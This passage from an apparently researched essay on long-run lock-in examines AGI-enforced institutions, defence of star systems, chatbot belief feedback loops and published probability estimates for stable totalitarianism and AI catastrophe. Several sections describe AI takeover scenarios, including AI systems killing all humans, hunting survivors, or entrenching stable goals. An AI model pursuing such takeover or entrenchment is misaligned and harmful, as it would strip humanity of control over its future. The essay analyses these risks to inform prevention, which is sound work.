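How long a lock-in could last also depends on what the institution is willing to give up. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since a stagnant civilisation could last that long. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel, which would expose the institution to risks from aliens and unknown physics. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

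### Dividing up the stars

Lock-in may not need a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them, and the first division of space would persist without anyone enforcing it. MacAskill discusses several ways of making that division in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would keep their share of power indefinitely, while under an auction the richest groups would. Later trades and gifts could change who owned what, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first.

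The division could come soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it.

The case for defence rests mostly on distance. An invading ship has to slow down at its destination without counting on help there. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that the ship must therefore carry its own braking fuel, which the attacker also has to accelerate at the start. If the ship travels at 20% of the speed of light and its engine expels exhaust at 5%, more than 50 tonnes must leave home for every tonne that arrives, while the defender has no comparable burden.

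Weapons meant only to destroy do not have to slow down before they arrive. A powerful enough laser would arrive without warning, because no signal can travel faster than light. But the beam cannot change course, and 80,000 Hours notes that someone in the Andromeda galaxy firing at ours would see targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but could hardly rely on hitting a target that deliberately kept changing course. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants.

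Distance is a much weaker defence within a galaxy. The nearest star is about four light years away, so an attacker there would have information less than a decade out of date by the time its beam arrived. The braking problem still protects territory from conquest, but not from destruction. Castles and trenches favoured defenders on Earth until new weapons were developed, and nobody knows what weapons an advanced civilisation would have. Even with secure borders, a group could hold the same stars for a billion years while its values changed completely. Distance in space is a reason to think that today's distribution of power might persist, but for a particular set of values to persist, the group would also need something like the AGI that guards the constitution.

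### Software that rots and rivals that compete

Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. He notes on Overcoming Bias that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change greatly, that people change their values within a lifetime, and that software never dies but "consistently rots".

Firms and nations are weak evidence for Hanson's objection, because their members come and go and nobody can restore a nation to an earlier version. Software is better evidence. An old program usually stops working even though every bit of it is intact, because the machines and programs around it have changed. Perfect copies of the ruler's AGI could become useless in the same way, following a constitution that no longer fits the world. The institution could respond by updating its systems, which would bring back the risk of drift, or by stopping the world from changing.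 The objection therefore leaves lock-in possible but suggests that the most reliable kind would be a stagnant one.

Hanson also doubts that any single power will take over the world. He thinks the only real route MacAskill offers is a sudden leap in which one AI outgrows everyone else combined, and he finds such leaps implausible. This is a reason to think a dominant institution is unlikely, but *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that one exists. MacAskill has since described routes to lock-in that do not need one. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, two countries sign a treaty and build all their police and military AIs to enforce it, and each checks that the other's AIs will do so.

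Karnofsky thinks lock-in is a real possibility but regards competition as the hardest source of change to eliminate. A government with complete control at home could still face an attack from abroad, and better technology would not obviously prevent that. But he suggests that military competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of centuries of progress in a few months, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy and leave each other alone, or if space settlements turned out to be easy to defend. He is "far from confident" in this reasoning and describes lock-in as one of the less developed parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks most of that argument holds without it.

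If competition continues, cultural evolution may favour values that help groups to grow or fight, even if a constitution is written to prevent this. Finnveden and colleagues reply that aligned AGI would weaken this pressure. Today a society that prizes leisure may lose to one that prizes work. With AGI, both could have equally hardworking machines, and the first society's machines would defend its way of life.

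The reply is more convincing about fighting than about growth. If two groups start equally rich, and one grows by 5% a year while the other spends more on temples and grows by 4.5%, the first will be over a hundred times as rich after a thousand years. That advantage stops growing once all the resources within reach have secure owners, so evolution may shape values mainly during expansion. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that future people could also foresee this and agree to limit it, but such an agreement would need enforcing.

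Karnofsky distinguishes between a world in which governments lock in whatever they choose, one in which unlimited competition fills the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, and one that remains truly unpredictable. The competitive world would have no ruler, but its long-run character could be nearly as fixed as if it had one. He also thinks the overall chance of lock-in grows with time, because a free society has to avoid it in every period, while a society that wants it may need only a few years to make it last indefinitely. This argument is weaker if free societies get better at protecting themselves.

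### Do all effects fade except extinction?

Some people accept that the long-term future matters enormously but think that nothing short of extinction can predictably change it. They expect the effects of dictatorships, wars and moral revolutions to fade eventually. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view persistence scepticism. If it is true, work on lock-in has no special long-term value and preventing extinction should come first.

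Sceptics can point out that hardly anything in recorded history has stayed fixed. MacAskill replies in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles into a slot. The analogy is only as strong as the reasons to think that history will settle too. Friction stops the ball, but history would settle only if the sources of change ran out, so MacAskill and the sceptics disagree about whether technology can remove death, rebellion, invention and war as sources of change.

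Persistence scepticism also weakens the long-term case for preventing AI takeover, which many of its supporters may not want. After a takeover, the AI systems would probably go on building a civilisation, even if they had killed every human. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, then preventing takeover, like preventing dictatorship, has no special long-term importance. *Beyond Existential Risk* states the sceptic's rule as maximising the probability that human-originating civilisation survives, and concludes that this rule would not support work on AI alignment. A sceptic can consistently accept this. But someone who wants to prevent takeover for the sake of the distant future already accepts that who controls a civilisation can have lasting effects, and so needs another reason to dismiss lock-in.

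Human extinction may be less distinctive than the sceptic assumes, because another civilisation could take our place. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space. On these rough figures, there is only about a one-in-four chance that human extinction would leave the region empty.

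### Beliefs that people and AI reinforce in each other

A weaker kind of lock-in could happen without AGI or a ruler. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots learn people's opinions from data, repeat them to users, and then learn from those users again. Each side treats the other's agreement as evidence, so both grow more confident without any new information.

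In their mathematical model, one AI adviser serves *N* − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps taking honest but imprecise measurements, and the AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. Suppose your measurements point to 12, the AI includes your estimate, and it announces an answer of about 12. You treat this as independent confirmation, so you count your own evidence twice. The AI then includes your increased confidence in what it tells everyone else.

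Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group settles on a wrong answer with certainty if

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

and converges on the truth otherwise. With 100 people and one AI, trust levels just above 0.1 on both sides are enough. Real measurements add evidence at a steady rate, but above this threshold the echoed confidence grows exponentially, so errors in the first few measurements overwhelm everything that comes later.

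The result is less alarming than it sounds. The theorem shows that the group will almost surely miss the exact truth, but not by how much, and even a very small error would count. The model also assumes that people never realise the AI has been learning from them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and knowledge that AI gains independently of people, could pull a real population back towards the truth. They add that people tend to trust each individual's opinion less as the group gets larger, so the condition does not automatically hold for a chatbot with millions of users.

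One simulation used 100 copies of a small language model in place of people. Each held an opinion on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model whose view was a summary of theirs. On all four questions tested, the group's opinions clustered near one extreme. This shows that the feedback loop between a group and its authority can operate in ordinary language, but copies of one model may agree with each other more readily than people do.

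The most relevant evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who analysed about 840,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They sorted the concepts in users' messages into a tree of related ideas and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the evidence for the simplest version of the hypothesis is mixed.

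Qiu and colleagues then looked at three dates on which a new version of a model replaced an old one. If the loop is real, a model trained on newer human data should speed up the loss of diversity. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates, although some other measures gave unclear results for the last date. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them. They call the evidence preliminary and are not sure why the drops occurred.

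We cannot tell from a year of messages to models now several generations old whether beliefs will stay fixed for a century, let alone a million years. People who raise a narrower range of moral topics with a chatbot may also hold opinions as varied as before. Still, if the loop is real, it could narrow the range of values people hold before anyone can write a constitution for an AGI to enforce.

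## How likely lock-in is, and how the estimates are made

An AI-enforced order could probably last a very long time if someone built one, but few people have estimated how likely that is. Published estimates range from about 1 in 30,000 to 5%. The strongest claim, that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, does not include a probability. The estimates differ partly because they cover different events and time periods.

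### Caplan's one in twenty

Caplan gave the oldest of these figures in his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He put a 5% probability on a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. He admitted that any answer involves guesswork, but he explained what would change his in a passage that 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality traits would lower his figure to 3% if people kept their reproductive freedom, and raise it to 10% if governments regulated the technology heavily, presumably because a government in charge of screening could select for obedience. His figure would drop to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall over the thousand years, and rise to 25% if that number fell to one.

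Almost all of the 5% therefore comes from futures in which countries merge or conquer each other. The figures also imply that Caplan put the probability of a single world state at no more than 20%, because a quarter of that probability counts towards his 5% total. Someone who agreed with him about dictators but expected today's countries to stay separate should give a figure close to 0.1%.

Unlike lock-in, the event Caplan estimates excludes a tyranny that rules a single continent forever and includes a world government that falls after 1,001 years. None of the conditions in the passage concerns AI.

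### Clare's calculation and its revision

In his 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare defines stable totalitarianism as a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. He estimates its probability over roughly the next century by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. The first version of the profile used different steps and gave a much lower estimate.

| | First version | Current version |
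|---|---|---|
| Technology | An AI system gives whoever controls it a decisive edge: 10% | Technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment possible: 25% |
| Actor | A totalitarian state gets it first, or the first state to get it becomes totalitarian: 3% | A leader or group tries to entrench its rule: 25% |
| Success | The state entrenches its rule for ever: 1% | They gain a decisive advantage over rivals and entrench their rule: 5% |
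| Product | 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000 | 0.31%, or 1 in 320 |

Clare rounded the product in the first version to 1 in 30,000, and 80,000 Hours rounds the product in the current version to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. In *Why Orwell would hate AI*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter announcing the profile, Clare called the chance "much less than 1%", which fits the first version better than the current one.

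Some readers thought 1 in 30,000 was far too low. They asked why the regime had to hold a decisive advantage from the start, whether it might begin as a democracy or even a company, and what justified the final 1%. When 80,000 Hours posted the profile on the EA Forum, it said it had already updated the article in response to feedback. The new steps partly answer the objections, because any leader or group can now make the attempt and gain the decisive advantage later.

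The total rose about a hundredfold. The three steps increased 2.5-fold, 8.3-fold and fivefold. The largest increase came from changing the second step from a totalitarian state winning a technological race to anyone making the attempt. The steps do not match exactly, because Clare moved the decisive advantage from the first step to the last. Still, both versions end in much the same event, and a hundredfold is a large change to get from describing the steps towards it differently. Clare is "pretty uncertain" about all the numbers and invites readers to substitute their own.

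Clare puts the last step at only 5% because a would-be eternal dictator would have to solve hard technical problems, defeat fierce resistance and anticipate every later change that might bring the regime down. The estimate is therefore low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. If people took the 0.3% figure as a reason to ignore the problem, there would be less resistance and the figure would be too low.

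### Arguments without a number

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about whether lock-in is feasible, but it briefly discusses how likely lock-in is. It first argues that if civilisation has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the probability is 1% after a century, about 10% after a millennium, 63% after ten thousand years and over 99.99% after a hundred thousand.

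We can infer little about this century from the argument, since a small yearly chance may take a very long time to add up. The argument also depends on the chance staying fixed. If the chance were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total would never reach 2%. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if many stable states are fairly likely now and all of them later become permanently very unlikely, then civilisation must already have stabilised in some minimal way. That is fair on their definition of lock-in, which covers any large and lasting fall in uncertainty. But people who worry about lock-in don't generally have in mind a civilisation that has permanently ruled out tyranny.

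The other arguments concern motives. Some rulers have wanted to fix the future. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and gave his monuments names meaning that they would stand forever. After he died, the old religion slowly returned and Egyptians tore down many of the monuments. More ordinary aims can also give people reasons to seek lock-in. A libertarian group might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom, and people with no settled view of the good might want stable conditions in which later generations can work it out. Many groups would agree that nobody should ever use a weapon that could destroy civilisation.

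Maintaining stability would take resources, but a society with AGI could be rich enough to have both stability and a very comfortable life for everyone. Finnveden and colleagues regard getting rival powers to agree as a much larger obstacle, although AI systems built to enforce a compromise might help there too. A government would not have to decide everything at the start, since it could extend its hold in stages and settle its aims along the way.

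Leaders might begin this process even if they didn't care about the distant future. AGI could speed up invention and political change so much that people would live through many upheavals in a normal lifetime. Leaders who only wanted to keep power until they died of old age might have to make society far more stable than it is today. Once they had built the institutions to do this, making them last a thousand times longer might take little extra effort.

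These arguments make some kind of lock-in look fairly likely after AGI, but they raise the probability of stable totalitarianism much less. Only a few of the motives for lock-in are tyrannical, and most are compatible with an order that people would be content to live under.

*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the stronger claim that lock-in is "reasonably likely" this century and at least as likely as extinction. The two main mechanisms it describes are institutions that AGI enforces and a lasting division of space. To get a number from this comparison, readers have to supply a probability of extinction. If that is 10%, for example, lock-in is at least 10% likely.

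The comparison also depends on what counts as extinction. An AI that killed everyone and built its own society would end humanity but not the civilisation that humans began. If "extinction" means the end of that civilisation, lock-in needs a much lower probability to be more likely than extinction. An order set up by AI systems also counts as lock-in, so a high probability of AI takeover is enough to make lock-in the more likely outcome, even if a permanent human dictatorship is unlikely.

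### What a panel of experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent figure that could be mistaken for an expert estimate of lock-in. It comes from a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons over several rounds, read what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated the severity of risks within their expertise.

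One of the 24 risks was power centralization, meaning AI-driven concentration of power and resources in the hands of certain groups. On average, the experts gave an 18.0% probability (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were, and 11% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, making it the second most common choice.

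In this study, however, harm can be catastrophic without being permanent. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial damage would qualify. "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" is also on the list of thresholds, but an expert could give a high probability while thinking only of financial damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million. They also warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

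The 18% does not give a probability of lock-in. Lock-in by 2030 is presumably a small part of it, but the experts did not say how small. Nor is the figure an upper limit on lock-in this century, because it only covers the years up to 2030. It does show that people who work on AI regard concentrated power as a serious near-term danger, which makes the early steps towards a human-led lock-in somewhat more plausible.

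### Why the figures differ

| Estimate | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours, first version | A totalitarian state uses AI to entrench itself for ever | "At some point" | 0.003% |
| 80,000 Hours, current version | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | About a century | 0.3% |
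| *Beyond Existential Risk* | Civilisation enters a state, or its basin of attraction, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave | This century | At least as likely as extinction |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI-driven power centralization | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 18% |

Caplan's figure is about 16 times Clare's current one, but it covers a period ten times as long. Spread evenly over ten centuries, his 5% is about 0.5% per century, which is close to Clare's 0.3%. We shouldn't read much into this agreement, because the two estimates cover different outcomes. Caplan's is for a world government that lasts a thousand years, while Clare's is for a regime that lasts many millennia but need not govern the whole world. Spreading the risk evenly is also doubtful for anyone who expects AGI soon, since most of the danger might then fall in the first century or two.

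The estimate also depends on what is assumed about AI. Clare's 0.3% includes a 75% chance that the technology won't make entrenchment possible within the century. Someone who is sure that it will should drop the first step and multiply the other two, which gives 1.25%, or 1 in 80. Arguments that assume AGI, such as those of Finnveden and colleagues, should be compared with the 1.25% figure.

The definition of lock-in probably affects the estimates most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives this century a 0.3% chance of a permanent world tyranny, a 2% chance that one large country becomes a permanent tyranny, a 5% chance that AI systems with stable goals take over, and a 10% chance that a few powers divide up space for good. If the four events are independent, the chance of at least one is about 16.5%. This person could report the probability of lock-in as 0.3% or as 16.5%,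 depending on which events she counts, and a reader who saw only one of the numbers would badly misjudge her views.

### One path or several

Clare's profile describes four ways stable totalitarianism could arise. A totalitarian government could gain a decisive lead and dominate the world. International institutions built to manage global risks could gradually become tyrannical, or totalitarians could capture them. Someone in a free country could use AI to destroy its democracy and become dictator. A totalitarian government could also entrench itself in one large country using tools it bought, copied or stole.

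The calculation doesn't seem to cover all four. Its last step requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a government may not need if it only wants to rule its own country forever. Yet Clare suggests that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. If "rivals" means other states, the calculation omits this path. With the other steps unchanged, a 20% chance of successfully entrenching one country, instead of 5%, would give this path a probability of 1.25%, four times the published total.

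Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one path to lock-in gives the probability of that path. Lock-in could still be likely even if that path is improbable, because it could happen in other ways. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes some that don't require a conqueror, such as a treaty that two countries' AI systems enforce, or a first division of the stars that nobody can later overturn.

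The estimate for a single path can also be too low if it ignores that early steps can make later ones more likely. The probability of each later step should assume that the earlier ones have happened, which is easy to forget. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the developments that help someone concentrate power can also help that person lock in their views. For example, AI that can process enough data to find every dissident would be useful for both.

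Suppose we think AI is equally likely to be a strong or weak tool of control, and we give Clare's steps the following probabilities in each case.

| | Strong AI | Weak AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment is possible | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Someone tries | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| They succeed | 9.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| All three | 1.92% | 0.001% | 0.96% |

The averages for the separate steps match Clare's figures, but the chance that all three happen is 0.96%, about three times the 0.31% we get by multiplying those averages. This is because, if entrenchment is possible, we are probably in the world where AI is strong. The right figure is then 41% for the second step and about 9% for the third. Clare says that his 5% assumes that entrenchment is possible and that someone tries, so he may have allowed for this, but readers who use their own numbers may not allow for it.

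An estimator can also make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing the story that leads to it into enough steps. Few people feel confident enough about a political forecast to assign it more than 90%. If they give each of ten steps 90%, the whole story has a probability of 35%. With twenty steps, it falls to 12%.

Listing many paths has the opposite effect. People are also reluctant to write down probabilities far below 1%, so twenty imagined paths at 1% each add up to about 20%, even if most of them should be one in ten thousand. Paths may also overlap, and counting the same event twice inflates the total. For example, a leader who captures a global institution and uses AI to become a dictator fits both the second and the third of Clare's paths. Paths can also exclude each other, since two different regimes cannot both rule the whole world for ever.

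Shared conditions can cause an even larger error. Suppose an estimator lists ten paths to lock-in and gives each a probability of 15%. Adding them gives 150%, which is impossible, and treating them as independent gives 80%. But if every path needs technology that makes entrenchment possible, and the chance of having that technology is 25%, then the total cannot exceed 25%, however many paths there are.

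Combining the expert panel's estimates as if the risks were independent would be the same mistake. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. On that assumption, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

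A better estimate would multiply the probability of the shared condition by the probability that at least one path leads to lock-in if that condition holds. With Clare's 25% for the technology, the result is 1.25% if the second probability is 5%, and 10% if it is 40%. Nearly all the disagreement is about the second probability, and no published estimate derives it from a full list of paths with their overlaps removed.

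### Why nobody can score these forecasts

People usually judge forecasters by their record. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over many forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This method needs many forecasts that resolve within a reasonable time, and lock-in provides at most a few such forecasts. The event Clare forecasts takes about a century to begin and many millennia to confirm. Caplan's forecast could take two thousand years to resolve.

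Even waiting a century to see whether lock-in occurs would hardly help us judge the estimates. Suppose we are equally confident in two forecasters, one who puts the chance of lock-in within a century at 0.3% and another who puts it at 5%, and a hundred years pass without lock-in. The first gave this outcome a 99.7% probability and the second gave it 95%, so our confidence in the first should rise only from 50% to about 51%. Lock-in would be strong evidence for the second forecaster, but it would come too late to be useful.

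It is also hard to say what would count as lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it using the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign, which nobody has. Luck also affects how long a regime lasts, so a very stable one may collapse after 900 years and a fragile one may survive. If stability grows gradually, as Finnveden and colleagues think it might, lock-in may not happen on any particular date.

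Forecasters can be scored on nearer events that would make lock-in more or less likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several developments that might have an indefinite influence:

- whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic;
- which goals developers give to the first AI systems that match human abilities;
- how the first global governing institution is set up;
- what legal status digital beings receive at first;
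- which rules govern the allocation of resources in space.

The first of these is the easiest to track, because researchers already measure it. V-Dem, an institute that studies democracy, classifies about half of the world's countries as autocratic and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators. According to 80,000 Hours, the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago. For lock-in, though, a worldwide count is less informative than what happens in the few countries that might lead in AI. The number of independent countries is another possible indicator, since under Caplan's conditional figures a steady fall would raise his estimate considerably.

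Changes in how governments use AI may be visible earlier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in different kinds of regime and identifies six features that can further authoritarianism:

- overreliance on automation;
- the integration and centralisation of data on a mass scale;
- the co-optation and merging of administrative and military infrastructure;
- gaps in oversight and regulation;
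- weak compliance by users;
- harms to protected groups.

Outsiders could look for some of these features without access to a government's secrets. But the comparison found that the features do not correspond closely to the type of regime and do not depend on very advanced AI. They may therefore be good warning signs of creeping authoritarianism but provide little evidence of whether it would last.

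An indicator is useful to the extent that it is more common in worlds heading for lock-in than in other worlds. Suppose we start with a 1% probability of lock-in, and governments then merge their databases. We think this has a 95% chance of happening if lock-in is coming and an 80% chance if it is not, so our probability should rise only to 1.2%. Suppose instead that the ruler of a leading military power replaces her officers with AI systems that obey her alone. We think this has a 50% chance of happening if lock-in is coming and a 2% chance if it is not, so our probability should rise to about 20%. The percentages are again invented, but the second event is much stronger evidence than the first. Trends that are likely with or without lock-in should change our estimates very little, even when they are worrying for other reasons.

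Near-term events can test some of Clare's three steps better than others. Engineers can test whether AI systems keep their goals through repeated copying and updating, which bears on whether entrenchment is possible. Political scientists can count leaders' attempts to escape elections, courts and term limits, which bears on whether someone will try. For the last step, they could track how far the leading country is ahead in military AI and whether other countries resist attempts to exploit the lead. That would test whether anyone gains a decisive advantage, but not whether the resulting lock-in would be permanent. Even a forecaster with an excellent record on coups and elections over ten years would have no record of predicting whether regimes last ten thousand years.

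## How likely the other threats are, and whether the figures can be compared

Many more people have estimated the chance of a catastrophe from AI, pandemics or nuclear war than the chance of lock-in. Their figures for a single threat can differ more than a hundredfold, partly because they disagree about the risk and partly because they estimated different events over different periods. None of those events matches lock-in exactly.

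### Ord's figures and the tournament

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from AI at 10%, from engineered pandemics at 3.3% and from nuclear war at 0.1%. These were one philosopher's considered guesses. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested what a large group would conclude if its members had to debate each other.

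The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October of that year. Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts about it, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among the participants. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, worked on them in teams and wrote down their reasoning. The institute gave prizes for good reasoning, hoping that participants would make each other more accurate.

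It is difficult to reward accuracy on a question that can't be resolved until 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who predicted this best scored highest. This method rewards knowing what others think, so it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

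Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, notes that people with high scores tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth may have been better forecasters. But superforecasters are also a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have found each other's answers easy to guess.

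The institute defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The two groups disagreed especially sharply about AI. The median AI expert put extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Sceptical participants argued that millions of people live in remote places, where AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. More worried participants argued that AI might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether advanced enough AI would arrive in time. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median from 0.225% to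 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Doubts about AGI arriving by then therefore lowered both groups' estimates but explain little of the gap between them.

The first results do not settle which group was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result that language models achieved on MATH, a test of mathematical problem solving, while superforecasters had given it 9.3%. This is some reason to trust the superforecasters less about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it is weak evidence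 about whether such AI would kill everyone.

Waiting a few more years may not narrow the disagreement much either. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median pair of sceptical and concerned forecasters was 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Learning the answer to one of the most informative questions that resolve by 2030 would close that gap by only about 1.2 points.

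### Newer surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of its questions, on the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median answer to this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

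AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Only about 10% of the researchers invited had replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less. The respondents also disagreed widely, with a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

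The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel about catastrophes under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 with slow progress and 10% with rapid, using the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity dying.

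Instead of giving a number for climate change, 80,000 Hours judges warming above 6°C to be roughly as likely over the next century as a large nuclear war or a pandemic that kills over 100 million people. But it finds nothing in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to suggest that warming would destroy civilisation, since most of the Earth would still be habitable even at 6°C.

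| Threat | Event | Period | Source and date of estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | Ord, 2020 | 10% |
| AI | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | Hadshar, tournament of 2022 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| AI | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Hadshar, tournament of 2022 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
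| AI | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Portfolio, survey of December 2024 | AI researchers 10% |
| AI | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, panel of May–June 2026 | Experts 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | Ord, 2020 | 3.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | Hadshar, survey after the tournament | Superforecasters 0.01% |
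| Engineered pandemics | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Hadshar, survey after the tournament | Superforecasters 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | Ord, 2020 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | Hadshar, tournament of 2022 | Superforecasters 0.074% |
| Nuclear war | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Hadshar, tournament of 2022 | Superforecasters 4% |
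| Climate change | Warming above 6°C | Next century | 80,000 Hours, current guide | About as likely as a large nuclear war |

The tournament's pandemic figures deserve less weight than the others. The institute's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens would spread dangerous information, so participants answered those questions once, in the later survey, without debating them in teams.

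### Deaths, extinction and lost potential

The order of the threats can reverse depending on which event is forecast. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

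A lower threshold can change an estimate even more. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage enough to count as catastrophic. The tournament's AI experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.35% chance, but it had to kill about 800 million people to count. Saeri and colleagues point to this difference in thresholds when they compare their results with forecasting tournaments.

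People who talk about the probability of "doom" often don't specify an event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the word can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Even careful writers confuse these meanings. Astral Codex Ten describes Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction by 2100 and calls it 16 times the superforecasters' estimate, but Ord's figure runs to 2120 and includes collapses and dystopias that leave people alive. Someone could consistently accept both numbers if she thought most existential catastrophes would not kill everyone.

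Death counts are an especially poor measure of lock-in. Most of the table's rows would exclude a ruler who entrenched herself forever without killing many people. A ruler who killed a billion people but lost power ten years later would count as a catastrophe, even though she locked nothing in.

### Decades, centuries and conditions

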